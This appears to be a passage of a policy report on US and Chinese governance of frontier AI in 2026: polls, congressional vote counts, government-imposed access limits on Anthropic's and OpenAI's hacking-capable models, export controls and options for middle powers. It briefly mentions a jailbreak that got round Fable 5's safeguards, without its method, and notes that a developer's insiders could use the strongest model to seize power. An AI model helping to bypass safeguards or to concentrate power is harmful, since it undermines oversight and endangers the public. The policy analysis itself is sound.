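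Earlier promises are a reason for caution about all of them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Each company kept the right to decide when its models had reached that point. A law that let an independent agency decide would remove that conflict of interest, and Amodei's support for such a law is more persuasive than another promise would be. But he risks less than it might seem, because he has left the thresholds open and can still argue over them later.

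### What voters have changed

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent said so. Wiblin cites a figure of 67 percent, with only 2 percent saying development was too slow, and says that four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if these slowed development. Republicans were almost as likely to agree as everyone else. However, people who think AI is moving too fast may want safety tests or job protection rather than a halt, and may not want to give up the AI tools they already use.

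So far, public concern has produced disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make frontier developers more open about safety. Congress came close to blocking such laws. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the attempt in June 2025 to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate abandoned in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The three state laws can expose a careless developer, but they do not forbid anyone to train a more capable model.

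The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Wiblin puts them at 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by refusing to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Task | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
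|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |

Supporters of a binding limit may be able to win over four Republican senators, since some Republicans already support AI regulation, but winning over eleven would be much harder. Democrats may not all agree either, and the Associated Press found no consensus in December on which ideas should go into a final law. Trump's term will end about two weeks after this Congress does, so unless he changes his mind, supporters will need a two-thirds majority or another way around his veto until 2029.

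Congress could get around a presidential veto by adding AI rules to a bill the government cannot easily do without, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Senators can also question or reject Trump's nominees, and committees can require companies to testify about their training runs and safety tests. Wiblin expects these methods to achieve something, perhaps better protection for whistleblowers or stronger security for model weights, but doubts they can slow the race enough. He wants California to act while Congress cannot.

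A campaign group called Irreplaceable is trying to build support for a halt to all frontier development. It has modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which won enormous public support but never obtained a freeze.

Wiblin thinks that only another shock, at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face, would change Trump's mind or produce a two-thirds majority. He therefore wants supporters to draft good laws before one happens. But the effect of a shock would depend on who seemed responsible. If an American model disabled a power grid, the case for stopping would be stronger, but Congress might decide to race harder if the model were Chinese.

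## Who gets access to the strongest systems

American law did not limit AI training in 2026, but companies and officials limited who could use the newest models. They restricted four releases between April and September, each time because the models were unusually good at hacking.

### From Mythos to GPT-6 Astra

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic needed no legal authority to restrict access, because a company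 that keeps its model's weights private can choose its customers.

Later that month Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve both the government and more customers. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion. Anthropic could have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its already bad relationship with the government.

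The delay lasted about a month. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. That was twice as many organizations as the White House had opposed adding.

Anthropic then released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, was for a smaller group. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a license, even inside the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. That evening, Amazon's cloud division said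 Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reports.

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found one in Fable 5. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

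On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a list of companies but not the general public. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

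DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. The 18-day order therefore gave the government a say in later releases. An American official told Axios that the controls had been effective in "ensuring Anthropic worked with the administration" (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

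OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release, which began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", but in public OpenAI called the limits voluntary and said it had shared the partners' names with the government. Its talks with officials had begun before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but by the launch it had seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. The public got the model on July 9, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government, Fortune (2026) reports.

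Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models, but a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

OpenAI itself imposed the limits on GPT-6 Astra. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had placed GPT-5.6 below OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk because, in tests, the model found flaws in web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for approved defenders through a program called Daybreak.

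| Models | Who decided | Authority | Who had access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Control of its own product | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | From April 7, with no general release planned |
| Mythos Preview expansion | White House | None; a request | Existing partners | About a month |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control law | No customers; from June 26, over 100 American organizations for Mythos 5 | 18 days |
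| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None; a request | 20 partners at first | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities | OpenAI | Its own safety rules | A small group of testers | From September, with wider access planned |

The companies' own limits have lasted longest, and they are becoming more routine. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

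### What an order can reach

The June order worked quickly because it needed only one letter to one company. Fable 5's weights were on servers where Anthropic could turn off access, and users could reach the model only through those servers. A regulator could cut off access to any model that its developer hosts in the same way, as long as the developer obeys.

The legal basis was less secure. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

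But it isn't clear that answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the regulations require a release of the underlying technology, and a customer who types a question never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to software sold in a form that only machines can read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code, yet giving such software to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the order.

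The order did not stop development. Anthropic kept the weights and could keep training new models, and its American employees could still use its existing ones. A longer ban might have slowed its research, since foreigners make up a large part of the staff at such companies. Rozenshtein notes that it could also have excluded some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

Nor could such an order recall weights that a developer had already published. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available.

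Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave the government an incentive to end the dispute quickly. It may not have that incentive next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers could separate foreigners from Americans, the government could cut off the rest of the world for months with little effect on American voters.

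Limits on access can still slow other countries' developers. Anthropic says it detected nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and other Chinese companies. One anonymous person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, said Zhipu (also called Z.ai) missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

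Cutting off rented chips could do more than blocking distillation. Since November 19, foreign data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies have needed American permission. Some existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027, to get it, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects a gap of a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the later training that refines a model, while limits on rented chips affect the huge first stage that a new flagship requires.

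### China's controls on its own models

The Chinese government has also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. In June its commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, three people told Reuters (Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The talks covered both closed and open-weight models. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of such technology as a possible national security offense, Fortune (2026) reports.

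On October 16 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes controls on the weights and source code of models that pass certain thresholds, such as having at least two trillion weights or ranking among the world's ten best. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same number President Biden used in 2023. The two accounts differ on whether the rules would apply only to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public.

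A limit on size alone would be easy to get around. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with two or three trillion. Such a model would fall under the size limit but could still be among the world's ten best. But restricting models by rank is an odd way to prevent misuse, because a model that can attack a power grid is just as dangerous after ten better models have appeared. It makes more sense as a way to protect a commercial or military lead.

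The ministry cites safety as its reason. It says some of the technologies could help terrorists or other attackers write malicious code and break into sensitive systems, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. But the draft would let foreigners keep using even the restricted models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies could cut off anyone who misused those services.

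The Chinese draft would regulate the transfer of weights but leave services open. This is almost the reverse of the June order in the United States, in which the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from a service even though the weights had never left Anthropic's control. Many foreign customers rely on both American services and Chinese downloads, so both measures could affect them.

So far the Chinese rules have not stopped open releases. The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and open-source projects could get automatic licenses. Companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the draft became final, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk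 thinks officials are using the registrations to learn what companies export before deciding what to license. If officials later decided to restrict open weights, the registrations would show them which companies to refuse.

### The options of middle powers

The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days because a US government department sent the company a letter. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that most countries depend on some part of the American technology industry, while others prefer China's open models. In June, the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which Chatham House expects would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

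A country can host a data center and still lose access to the strongest systems. OpenAI and the American government are supporting large sites in countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates. But the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a Norwegian using Fable 5 on a server in Norway would have lost access as quickly as anyone else. The host country would still have the building and the chips, and might persuade the owner to run an open-weight model on them.

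An open-weight model is the least expensive protection against losing access. A government can download the best one available, store it and adapt it to its own language and laws. The model would probably lag the best closed ones by months rather than years. But someone else decides whether to publish the next version. Indian companies that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models face this uncertainty now that China has proposed its export rules.

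Several countries could instead pool their money and chips to train a shared model. Enough chips to repeat the largest known training run of 2025 would cost about $4.7 billion, or less than $1 billion each for five countries. Each member could keep a copy of the weights so that none could cut off the others, though every extra copy would be another target for thieves. The group would still have to buy chips from companies that need American export licenses, and its model would probably be a generation or more behind the strongest systems. The model would let hospitals and ministries keep working if a foreign government cut off their access to other systems, but it would be a poor way to compete with OpenAI.

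Under a third approach, a country would adopt American export controls and security rules, and in return the United States would promise it access to the best models. A few countries have a lot to offer, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea with its memory chips, but most have much less.

The value of the promise would depend on how hard it was to break. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of June 26, reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", so even an approved organization could not count on keeping its access. A treaty could require six months' notice before a cutoff. It could also place a copy of the model's weights on the ally's territory, under guards from both countries, for use if the service stopped. The American government would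 probably resist placing a copy abroad, because a foreign government could get the model by seizing the building.

### Who should choose the users

Vetted access gives defenders time. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and attackers could have used the same model to find them if Anthropic had released it to everyone. A developer can also watch a small group of users closely and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

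The head start may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 just 80 days after Mythos Preview and, citing its own result, described the new model as competitive with Mythos on a single test of hacking ability. OpenAI had safeguards, but a less careful company might follow. Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them, and Anthropic says the slow part is now checking reports and distributing repairs.

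A short list leaves out most defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners would be one in a thousand. Those partners include some of the companies best able to protect themselves, while a small hospital has to wait for others to repair the software it uses. Restrictions based on nationality can also exclude foreign experts who test models for danger. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Chatham House warns that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on.

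Altman wrote that extensive safety testing is "not a bad idea" but that he doesn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers," CNA reports. He has an obvious commercial interest in choosing them himself, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. A company can favor a large customer over a more deserving one, just as a government can favor a friendly company.

However, a government can do more harm by choosing unfairly, because it can exclude a customer from every company's models at once. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics complained the American system had no published criteria and no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called it "a backdoor licensing regime". There were also signs of favoritism. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable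 models from other companies. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic while his department was fighting the company in court.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a clear procedure, as Amodei does. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. With standards in place, officials could decide what customers must do to qualify, such as prove their identity and secure their computers, without deciding which companies deserve to win. Anyone who met the standard would get access, and anyone refused would get written reasons and could appeal. This would answer most of Altman's objection, but it would do nothing about the people inside a developer, who have the strongest model before any customer does and could use that advantage to seize power.

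### Sharing benefits without sharing weights

A developer can share what a model produces without sharing the model itself. Project Glasswing already does this on a small scale. Mythos found the old flaw in OpenBSD, the system's maintainers repaired it, and anyone who installs the update is safer without using Mythos. MAGIC, the single world laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would share its discoveries in the same way. But the owner would still choose which problems the model works on, so a laboratory run by rich countries might spend years on those countries' diseases before it turned to malaria.

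Hosted access lets people choose their own problems, but somebody has to pay for the computing power. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. Divided among 200 organizations, that would be $500,000 each. Among 200,000, it would be $500 each. At Anthropic's price, $500 would buy about four million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, even if users weren't charged for input. A program that offered every country serious use of a frontier model would have to reserve many chips that could not then serve paying customers.

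The two methods also differ in how long the benefit lasts. The United States could withdraw hosted access in an evening, as the EU discovered in June, but it could not withdraw a vaccine recipe or a repaired operating system it had already shared. Countries that agreed to give up their own AGI projects in return for a share of the benefits would therefore have reason to ask for lasting results before dismantling anything.
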